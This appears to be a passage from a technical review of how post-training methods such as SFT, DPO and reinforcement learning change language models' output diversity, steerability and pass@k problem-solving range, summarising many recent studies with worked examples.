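Different companies' models can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They took 50 answers to each request from each of the 25 models they describe in detail. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

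High similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them were above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers from the same model, 61 percent were above 0.8, under a sampling method intended to increase diversity. Some convergence remains against the stricter baseline, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

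They also re-examined the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues' report that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In a larger set of the original data, 90 percent of the answers used the river and only 3 percent used weaving, with many other images making up the rest. So the models concentrated heavily on one idea but still produced others. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but nobody has measured how often they would do so in reply to the same request.

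Neither paper compares models before and after tuning, so the similarity could come from any training stage. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' outputs as possible causes. Companies that fine-tune on answers from the same few chatbots could end up with similar models even if their preference training has nothing in common.

### Models that are too diverse

A fall in diversity is a fault only if the model ends up less varied than it should be. Skobelev and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on survey answers, define the right amount by reference to a target population. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

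C(p) = Σ p(y)²

If ten answers are equally likely, C is 0.1. The ratio of the model's C to the population's is above 1 if the model repeats itself too much and below 1 if it is too diverse.

A version of this measure for programming replaces exact matches with the similarity of two programs' structure, and compares models' programs with solutions people had submitted to the same problems. Four instruction-tuned models had typical ratios between 0.74 and 1.64. The two Gemma models were less diverse than the human solutions, and the two Qwen models were more diverse. Fine-tuning on the human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1, making the Qwen models less diverse.

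A theorem explains why this should happen with enough data. If p is the population's distribution and q is the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

SFT minimises this KL divergence, so a model that fits its examples well must also come close to their diversity. For example, a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the gap in collision probability to 0.1. With too few examples, SFT can reduce diversity. One Qwen model started close to the human level on a US survey. After a little fine-tuning it repeated itself 2.22 times as often as people did, then recovered with more fine-tuning. From about 3,000 examples onward, every model stayed within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys.

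SFT therefore moves a model's output diversity towards that of the training examples, and has no built-in tendency to reduce it. Examples written by two other models are likely to have limited diversity.

### The share due to preference training

On both of Olmo's longer paths, the stages that reduced diversity removed 66 points in total. DPO accounted for 4 of these points (6 percent) in Think and 23 (35 percent) in Instruct. It removed only 11 percent of the diversity that Think still had at that stage, but 37 percent of what remained in Instruct. In West and Potts's games, DPO accounted for 36 and 43 percent of the total decline in hide and seek, and 51 and 68 percent in rock paper scissors. Preference training's share of the loss therefore varies even when the method is the same, depending on the task and on how much variety SFT has left.

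These figures may understate the influence of preference training, because much SFT data now comes from models that have already been through it. Olmo's Instruct data included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The highly rated outputs used to train text-davinci-002 also came mostly from earlier tuned models. In such cases, SFT may pass on a loss of diversity that preference training caused in another model, and a stage-by-stage comparison will attribute that loss to SFT.

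Kirk and colleagues' two tasks happen to differ in where their SFT examples came from. In summarisation, the examples came from Reddit users, and RLHF clearly reduced diversity. In instruction following, they came from text-davinci-003, which had itself gone through RLHF, and further RLHF made no measurable difference to diversity. The SFT model may have already inherited most of the narrowing from text-davinci-003, although the long answers and unsuitable diversity measures could also explain the result.

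## Whether the missing answers can still be elicited

A tuned model that almost never gives a certain answer may still be able to give it. The ability may be intact but unused, and an ordinary request will bring it out. It may be harder to elicit, and appear only after an unusual prompt, many samples or a little more training. Or tuning may have erased it, in which case relearning it should take about as long as teaching it to a model that never had it.

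Better prompts recover much of the lost variety in open-ended writing. But a model trained towards one side of a disagreement may stop taking the other side even when told to. A little further training can restore that ability.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who measured annotators' preference for typical text, also proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The user can also ask for only unlikely responses, such as those with probabilities below 0.10. Lowering this threshold makes the answers more varied.

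The idea is that preference training makes a model give the most typical answer, but what counts as typical depends on the request. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a very common joke, while the most typical reply to a request for several jokes with probabilities should resemble the spread of jokes in the pretraining data. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus. When asked directly for a state, it kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

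Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, measured by embedding distance. The pretrained model behind Tülu 3 70B scored 45.4 percent for diversity on poems. After DPO, the tuned model scored 10.8 percent with direct prompting and about 30 percent with verbalized sampling, so changing the prompt recovered more than half of the lost diversity.

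People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities too helped little on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o scored 89.8 percent for coverage when simply asked for all the answers and 84.3 percent with verbalized sampling.

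The basic method lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models such as GPT-4.1-mini. Two variants improved quality in the larger models. One asks the model to reason first, and the other requests more answers over several turns. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. On factual questions with many valid answers, almost all the responses remained correct.

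In verbalized sampling, a model writes several answers as a list, so its earlier answers are in its context and it can avoid repeating them. It can't do this across separate requests. The results therefore show that tuned models can still write varied answers, but not that they would produce them at the pretrained model's frequencies.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Tuned models often describe a distribution better than they sample from it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to toss a biased coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time. It gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. For five of six common distribution types, the model correctly stated the type and parameters at least 90 percent of the time, but its samples were still far off. Larger models did no better, and the best prompting or sampling method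 removed only 19 percent of the error.

Further training helped much more. Arabi and colleagues sampled a group of answers and rewarded each according to

2 × (target probability − share of the other samples with the same answer)

With heads at 68 percent, this reward is about −1.35 for each heads and about +1.35 for each tails. One to three GPU-hours of training with this reward lowered the probability of heads to 4.1 percent, which was still eight times too high. The experiments started from a model that had already been tuned, so they don't show how much of the original error came from tuning.

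The same gap appears when models estimate the distribution themselves. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tasks, most general-purpose models came closer to the spread of human answers when they described it than when researchers sampled them repeatedly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B named very few different flight destinations when asked for one at a time, at both temperature 0.2 and 1.0. Asking once for the whole distribution produced a much wider spread.

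### What higher temperature recovers

Raising the temperature makes rare good answers more likely, but it also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose one acceptable next token has a probability of 95 percent, four other acceptable tokens have 1 percent each, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 1 percent. At temperature 1.5, the four alternatives rise from 4 to 9 percent in total, while the nonsense rises from 1 to 46 percent.

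Truncation can remove the nonsense if the acceptable tokens all rank above it. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested this on a request for a random US state. They gave the sampling software the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid. With that number and the right temperature, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave only valid answers, evenly distributed. The model had already ranked the valid tokens first, but the usual truncation rules had cut the list in the wrong places.

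Stories were harder, because acceptable tokens were mixed with bad ones far down the ranking. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues allowed only acceptable tokens in the first two positions, embedding diversity was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard truncation rule and 0.25 with no truncation. Each figure had an uncertainty of more than 0.1, so the differences are only suggestive.

They also proved that the losses multiply over the course of an answer. They defined diversity as the effective number of valid answers a model gives, divided by the number that exist. If token probabilities fall geometrically with rank, keeping nearly every answer valid limits diversity to about 1/2^m, where m is the number of positions with more than one valid choice. With ten such positions, the limit is about 0.1 percent, even if every valid token ranks above every invalid one.

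Other experiments with temperature also had mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to roughly match the entropy of its training data, and its text was worse at that temperature. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) generally found that a conversation among several models covered the widest range of meaning at intermediate temperatures. These results fit the earlier tests of text-davinci-002, whose answers turned into nonsense before they became varied.

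Adding the randomness before the model writes its answer seems to work better. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) samples a short statement of intent at its own temperature before writing the text. The outputs varied more in meaning at a given temperature, although those of instruction-tuned Qwen models still varied much less than those of pretrained ones. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models' outputs were about as diverse when they reasoned in a mixture of languages at temperature 1.0 as when they reasoned in English at 2.0.

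### Training a model towards one side

Prompting for a missing view works only if the model still follows the prompt. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training a model on one view damages its ability to express the opposite one. The study used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism, or comfort with uncertainty versus a preference for clear plans. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

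For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, making 12 runs per model and setting. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. They held out all questions about work and family, and a third of the other questions, for testing.

They measured three things:

- The default is the share of neutral questions on which the model prefers the trained side's answer.
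- Steerability is the share of questions on which the model follows instructions to take each side. It has to follow both.
- Recognition is the share of questions on which the model can pick out the answer that matches a described view. It has to do so for both views.

They also removed the answer options and had another model rate the free-form answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the trained or requested side. The table gives average ratings for Llama-3.1 on held-out questions. The last column shows the effect of further training on recognition questions, described below.

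| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default (1–7) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steerability (1–7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The models' default shifted first, within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability fell to 27 percent after 48 updates and to almost nothing by the end. The results were nearly the same for work and family, topics that never appeared in training, so the models had learned to favour one side of the underlying value, not just particular answers.

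After DPO, a model can have a one-sided default and still take the other side when told to. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every penalty strength tested. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80 percent at a penalty strength of β = 2, but both fell below 25 percent at β = 0.05.

Under RLHF, a β of 0.2 left the average default at 52 percent, while values of 0.02 and below moved it to between 86 and 96 percent. Steerability declined at every β, and faster when β was smaller. With the smallest β, 0.001, preference data in which annotators split 75 to 25 moved the default to 93 percent, about the same as unanimous data, and a 55 to 45 split moved it to 70 percent.

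Steerability fell much less in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones. After 1,314 SFT updates, Llama-3.1 was steerable on only 0.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions, but when asked to take the untrained side in free-form answers, it still averaged 4.89, slightly on the requested side. RLHF reduced free-form steerability more than SFT did, to between 4.3 and 5.5 averaged over both sides, and a larger β did not lessen that reduction.

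### Failing to recognise or declining to comply

A model asked to take a view may fail because it cannot tell which answer expresses that view, or because it can tell but gives the other answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues found that in most cases where steering failed, the model had also failed to recognise which answer expressed which view. After SFT, Llama-3.1 recognised both views on 11 percent of questions and followed both instructions on 0.9 percent. So on about a tenth of the questions, it recognised the right answers but did not follow both instructions.

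To test the connection between recognition and steerability, they trained the final Llama-3.1 models further, using only recognition questions with correct answers for both sides. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90 percent, including on work and family questions, while the models' default answers mostly stayed on the trained side. Recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may have come from practice with a closely related task.

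"Failure to recognise" may overstate what the models had lost. A model has to get both views right to pass a recognition question, so one that guessed at random would pass 25 percent of them. Llama-3.1 passed 11 percent, which suggests that it tended to choose the trained answer whichever view the question described. This may have been a learned habit, as its free-form answers suggest that it still understood the other view. On this evidence, training made the opposing view harder to elicit but did not erase it.

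A second experiment used survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagreed. On political questions, SFT lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent but raised recognition from 13 to 33 percent, so the two don't always fall together. Recognition training then raised both to about 65 percent.

### Why the optimum for each prompt does not predict this

The formula for π* treats a neutral question and the same question with an instruction as separate prompts, so it does not predict that training on one will change the answers to the other. Training does have this effect, because the network uses the same weights for both prompts.

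In a simple model of how this could happen, the log-odds that a language model gives an individualist answer equal its general lean plus the effect of any instruction. Asking for individualism adds 3, and asking for collectivism subtracts 3. With no lean, the language model follows either instruction 95 percent of the time. If training on neutral questions then raises the lean to 5, it gives the individualist answer to 99.3 percent of neutral questions and to 88 percent of those that ask for collectivism.

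The instruction still changes the log-odds by the same amount, but that is no longer enough to change the answer. If training had raised the lean only to 2, the individualist answer would still be the more likely default on every question, but the model would follow the collectivist instruction 73 percent of the time. DPO with a strong penalty had a similar result.

### Prescribing a mix of views

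Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to stop the default from collapsing. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training adds a penalty when the model's own mix differs from this target. If λ is the weight of the new penalty and β that of the usual KL penalty, the optimal share of each view is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−a) × (target share)^a, where a = λ / (λ + β)

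Suppose ordinary RLHF would give one view 98 percent of the time and the target is an even split. With λ equal to β, the optimum is 87.5 to 12.5. With λ equal to nine times β, it is about 60 to 40. The penalty changes how often each view appears, but it leaves the relative probabilities of the answers within each view as they were under ordinary RLHF.

One language model decides which prompts raise a given value and rates the answers on a seven-point scale. Training compares the ratings pooled over all relevant prompts with a target distribution. In one test, the reward favoured competitive achievement, and the researchers set a target for attitudes to hierarchy. The default on achievement rose from 43 to 97 percent, while the KL divergence from the target on hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In a second test, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

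Because the ratings are pooled, a model could meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. The researchers also have not tested whether the method preserves steerability.

### What remains inside the network

Early studies of tuned networks suggested that training can bypass an unwanted ability without removing it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 medium before and after using DPO to make it less toxic. Each of the network's layers contains 4,096 units. A unit becomes active when the network's representation of the text matches a certain pattern, and then adds a fixed vector to that representation, which makes some tokens more likely.

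They trained a simple classifier to detect toxic text from the network's internal representations, then found the 128 units whose vectors aligned most closely with the classifier's toxic direction. Several of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them in the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

DPO hardly changed GPT-2 medium's toxic vectors. Instead, small changes across all the layers shifted the network's representations so that the toxic units became active less often. Lee and colleagues made the model toxic again by reactivating those units, so in this case training had left the ability in place but unused. But GPT-2 medium is a small model from 2019, and training stopped after about 6,000 pairs of examples, so heavier training might change more.

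Jain and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2023 by fine-tuning models on synthetic tasks. They described fine-tuning as often adding a thin layer of new behaviour over abilities the network keeps. But *Represented but misread* showed in 2026 that information can survive in a network even when the ability that depends on it gets worse.

### Forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning

Training on one task can also reduce performance on unrelated ones. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduces it less than SFT does because it keeps the model closer to where it started.

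They confirmed this with a small network that classified images of digits and clothes. They trained it further on digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. Suppose the network labels an image of an even digit as 4 with probability 60 percent, as 8 with 29 percent and as 0 with 1 percent, and otherwise picks an odd label. Removing only the odd labels makes it fully correct, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the original. Always choosing 0 is just as correct, but the divergence is 4.6 nats.

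Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network with SFT on the correct labels that required the smallest divergence from the original model. It kept more of its ability to classify clothes than a network trained with reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning did. So SFT need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its examples stay close to what the model already does.

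This advantage depends on the task having several good solutions. In the cultural-value experiments, each question had two answers and the reward favoured one, so the best-scoring policy always chose the favoured answer, whether it learned through SFT or RLHF. No policy closer to the starting model scored as well. This may be why reinforcement learning protects unrelated skills but did not protect the opposing view.

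A model can score lower on a test after training and still have the ability being tested. Shenfeld and colleagues measured scores on earlier tasks, not how quickly the models could relearn them. In the cultural-value experiments, steerability fell almost to zero and then recovered after a few updates. A stricter test would give the same recognition training to a model that had never been steerable. If that model needed far more examples to reach the same score, the tuned model must have kept much of the ability.

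## Whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before

Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from RL with verifiable rewards, because counting solved problems requires a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. RLHF also trains on the model's own samples, but its reward model can score a well-written wrong answer above a correct one. If training with a reliable checker adds few new solutions, RLHF probably adds fewer. Where training with a checker does succeed, the result should carry over to RLHF only if the reward model identifies correct answers about as reliably as the checker.

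### The pass@k test

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is average accuracy. Suppose a test has ten problems, and the pretrained model solves each one in 10 percent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves each of seven problems in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
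|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 63% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The curves cross between 11 and 12 attempts. The usual reading is that training made the model more reliable and left it unable to solve three problems. But if its chance of solving each of those three had fallen to one in a thousand instead of zero, the trained model would reach 99.5 percent with 4,096 attempts.

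In practice, researchers draw n samples for each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With one correct sample out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent.

Reward tilting predicts no crossing on the training problems. If correct answers earn 1 and others 0, it changes a success rate s to

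s × exp(1/β) / [1 − s + s × exp(1/β)]

which is never lower than s. At β = 1, for example, 10 percent becomes 23 percent. A trained model that does worse on its own training problems at large k has therefore missed the optimum. For problems outside the training set, the formula makes no prediction.

### Pretrained models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they started from the pretrained models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 at three sizes, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For programming and images, they started from models that had already been tuned. They took 128 samples per problem on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

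The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the pretrained 32B model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

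The loss grew with training. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B changed during a GRPO run with no KL penalty. The model trained on 2,000 competition problems and was tested on 821 similar held-out problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
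| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model could solve about 58 fewer of its training problems than at the start, although solving them was its only objective. The training process caused this loss, not the objective.

After 150 steps, though, the loss was only about seven held-out problems. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three of the resulting models matched or slightly beat the pretrained model on the held-out problems at k = 256, and all six beat it on MATH500. So even their own data don't support the claim that pretrained models always win at large k.

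Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. A stronger penalty had similarly reduced diversity in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation runs. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the pretrained model recovered only part of the lost performance.

Average scores can hide which problems a model starts or stops solving after training, so Wu and colleagues compared results problem by problem, with up to 8,192 attempts at each in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. In all six of their main comparisons, the trained model lost more problems than it gained. The gap was smallest for a 14B version of Phi-4, which gained 16 problems and lost 23, and largest in absolute terms for a 1.5B model from the ProRL project, which gained 48 and lost 175.

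Some of these changes are due to luck. A problem that a model solves on average once in 8,192 attempts has a 63 percent chance of being solved at least once in a batch of that size, so two batches from the same model would give different results for it nearly half the time. But luck should produce gains as often as losses, so it can't explain a ratio of more than three to one between them.

Training on solutions from people or other models had a different effect from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with each method. The model gained 49 Olympiad problems and lost 25 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but gained 25 and lost 61 with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat the pretrained model at every k.

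*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a smaller replication. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. With 30 problems, that is a drop from 20 solved to 19, which could easily be noise. The starting model also had a thinking mode, which suggests that it had already been tuned. Verma considered the result strong enough to cancel a longer run but not to settle the general question.

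### Training on random rewards

If a model improves when its rewards are random, it can't be learning from them which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the best-known case, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

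One explanation is clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.1 is no longer rewarded for rising past 0.12 in one update, but a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08 because a probability cannot exceed 1. Random rewards push tokens up as often as down, but clipping limits increases only for the less likely tokens. Over many updates, this could favour outputs the model was already likely to produce, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included a code-like style of reasoning that works well on these problems.

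The explanation is disputed. Other researchers calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter and report gains in some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the main effect of clipped training on random rewards as a change in entropy. A third possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the remaining text for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

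The training prompts also matter. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, reproduced the Qwen gains with 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, the same random rewards barely helped on one mathematics test and lowered the score on another. Even with 100 mathematics prompts, the GSM8K accuracy of an OLMo 3 model that had gone through SFT fell from 86 to about 32 percent, while its general knowledge score hardly changed.

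*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with random tokens. The outcome of random-reward training still depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before those tokens. The input itself can prompt useful behaviour, which random rewards then reinforce by chance.

These results fit the view that training reweights what a model already does, but they account for only part of what correct rewards achieve. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark free of leaked problems.

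### Prolonged training

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argued that starting models catch up with RL-trained ones mainly in fields that pretraining had covered well. They claimed that in other fields, long RL training on varied tasks can substantially expand the range of problems a model can solve. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, used GRPO with a KL penalty, and added several measures to keep the model exploring.

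One of these was to replace the reference model periodically with the current policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains why a similar step was needed. When training continued without a reset, programming scores could drop suddenly, or progress could stall while the KL divergence jumped. Resetting the reference model and the optimiser allowed further progress.

Resets also weaken the penalty. If each round reached its optimum with the same reward, the policy after n rounds would be proportional to

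π₀(y|x) × exp(n r(x, y) / β)

Four rounds would therefore have the same optimum as one round with β divided by four.

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k for a successor model trained for more than 3,000 steps across five domains. The gains covered mathematics, programming and logic puzzles.

In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the ProRL v2 model gained 48 problems and lost 175. Of the gains, 39 were outside mathematics, as Liu and colleagues' argument would suggest, but so were 113 of the losses. The earlier ProRL model kept a clear lead over its starting model on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts tested. On a hard graph-colouring task, though, it answered 96 percent of questions correctly with one attempt, compared with 12 percent for the starting model, but both reached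 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28 percent and the starting model 4 percent with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent.

Prolonged training thus seems to have added solutions to a few kinds of puzzle but lost more on other problems. The starting model had also already been tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so this isn't a comparison with a purely pretrained model. Some of the problems that reinforcement learning "lost" may have been ones the model learned to solve through that earlier tuning.

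### Combining skills the model already has

A model might learn something new by combining steps it can already do separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with rules for transforming strings. One rule might reverse a string and another might double each letter. The composed task is to apply one after the other. They found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine rules it already knew, and count this as a new skill.

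The cleanest evidence comes from *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which uses an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules. A small network was pretrained on chains of basic rewrites, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. It solved new problems that the pretrained network rarely solved, even with far more samples. Fine-tuning the network on its own correct answers also helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. The pretraining data were fully known, so leaked test problems can't explain the result. However, the pretrained network did occasionally solve such problems, and pretraining had already covered all the basic rewrites.

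Similar results appear in tasks closer to ordinary mathematics. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems whose solution trees had new shapes. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and still struggled with some lopsided ones.

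*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other. On chains of three problems, a 4B model trained on these pairs scored 69 percent, compared with 40 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30B model scored 78 percent, compared with 58 percent. These scores are average accuracies over eight attempts, and the models given ordinary reinforcement learning could already solve many of the chains. The result therefore shows that the skill extends to longer chains, but it does not show that the models lacked the skill before training on pairs.

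In other experiments, reinforcement learning did little to help models solve new kinds of problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained this way often scored above 69 percent on separate mathematical skills but almost always failed problems that required combining two of them. Their accuracy on problems that required a new kind of strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests one reason. It used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems. This helped considerably if the preceding SFT data had included some chains of two, and not at all if it had included only single problems. The result conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding that knowing the separate skills is enough. Perhaps their starting models had already been trained on more tasks that chain steps together, but the experiments don't establish this.

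*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills helped less with the combined tasks. Many reinforcement learning datasets consist of unconnected problems, so studies that use them may underestimate what reinforcement learning can teach a model.

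### Reinforcement learning before any fine-tuning

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1B-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving copies along the way. To separate the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning, they applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies and after SFT to others.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent and also raised pass@32 substantially. When SFT came first, SFT greatly increased pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed slightly lowered it.

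Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities when applied directly to a pretrained model, and that earlier reports of narrowing reflect the preceding SFT. SFT can't be the whole explanation, since the mathematics runs by Yue and colleagues also started from pretrained models. However, Yue and colleagues used much stronger models and many more attempts than Bansal and colleagues did.

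From 10 billion tokens onward, direct reinforcement learning, SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning all reached similar pass@32 scores. Whether reinforcement learning seemed to expand or narrow the range of problems the model could solve therefore depended partly on whether the comparison started from the base model or the SFT model. SFT had already produced most of the available gains, so reinforcement learning had little to add to the SFT model.

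The result has other limits. Some runs from early copies failed completely, and Bansal and colleagues reported the successful ones. The gains were weaker on harder MATH problems. SFT with about 23 different solutions per problem beat direct reinforcement learning at k = 8 and k = 32. Also, 32 attempts are few for a model that starts at 2 percent, so the pretrained copies might have caught up with more attempts.

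### Agents and long tasks

An agent works through a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, and reading the results. Pretraining text contains fewer examples of this than of mathematics, so reinforcement learning might add more to a model's abilities on agent tasks than on mathematical ones.

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, trained GLM 4.5 Air to search document collections. One version practised writing reports from biomedical papers. After three rounds of training, its best score in two attempts was higher on average than the starting model's best score in sixteen. Scores improved at every number of attempts measured, not just for a single attempt.

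The measure here was the best score, not pass@k. Reports earned partial credit for each required fact, so a higher best score can mean that reports were more complete, not that the model solved new problems. The starting model had already been tuned and could work as a search agent. It scored 66 on this task before this training and 85 after. Sixteen attempts would also have been too few to show many of the crossings seen in mathematics.

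A second version of KARL was trained to find single facts. It solved, at least once, 37 percent of the questions that the starting model had failed in all sixteen attempts, although none of these questions was in the training set. The starting model would have solved some of them if it had been tested again, since a model with a 5 percent chance of success fails sixteen times in a row 44 percent of the time. The trained model also solved, at least once, every question that the starting model had always solved, which is a better record than in most mathematics studies.

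The training also improved how the agent summarised its earlier searches when it ran out of space. When the original GLM 4.5 Air searched and the trained model wrote the summaries, accuracy rose from 44 to 54 percent. So part of the gain came from better summaries during the search, not only from choosing better final answers.

Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about agents. They compared 14 pretrained models with their tuned versions on three tests of tool use, with 128 attempts per task. Because the pretrained models struggled with the required formats, the researchers gave them a simple prompt and a less strict way of entering commands. On one test, this help raised their average pass@32 from 15 to 49 percent.

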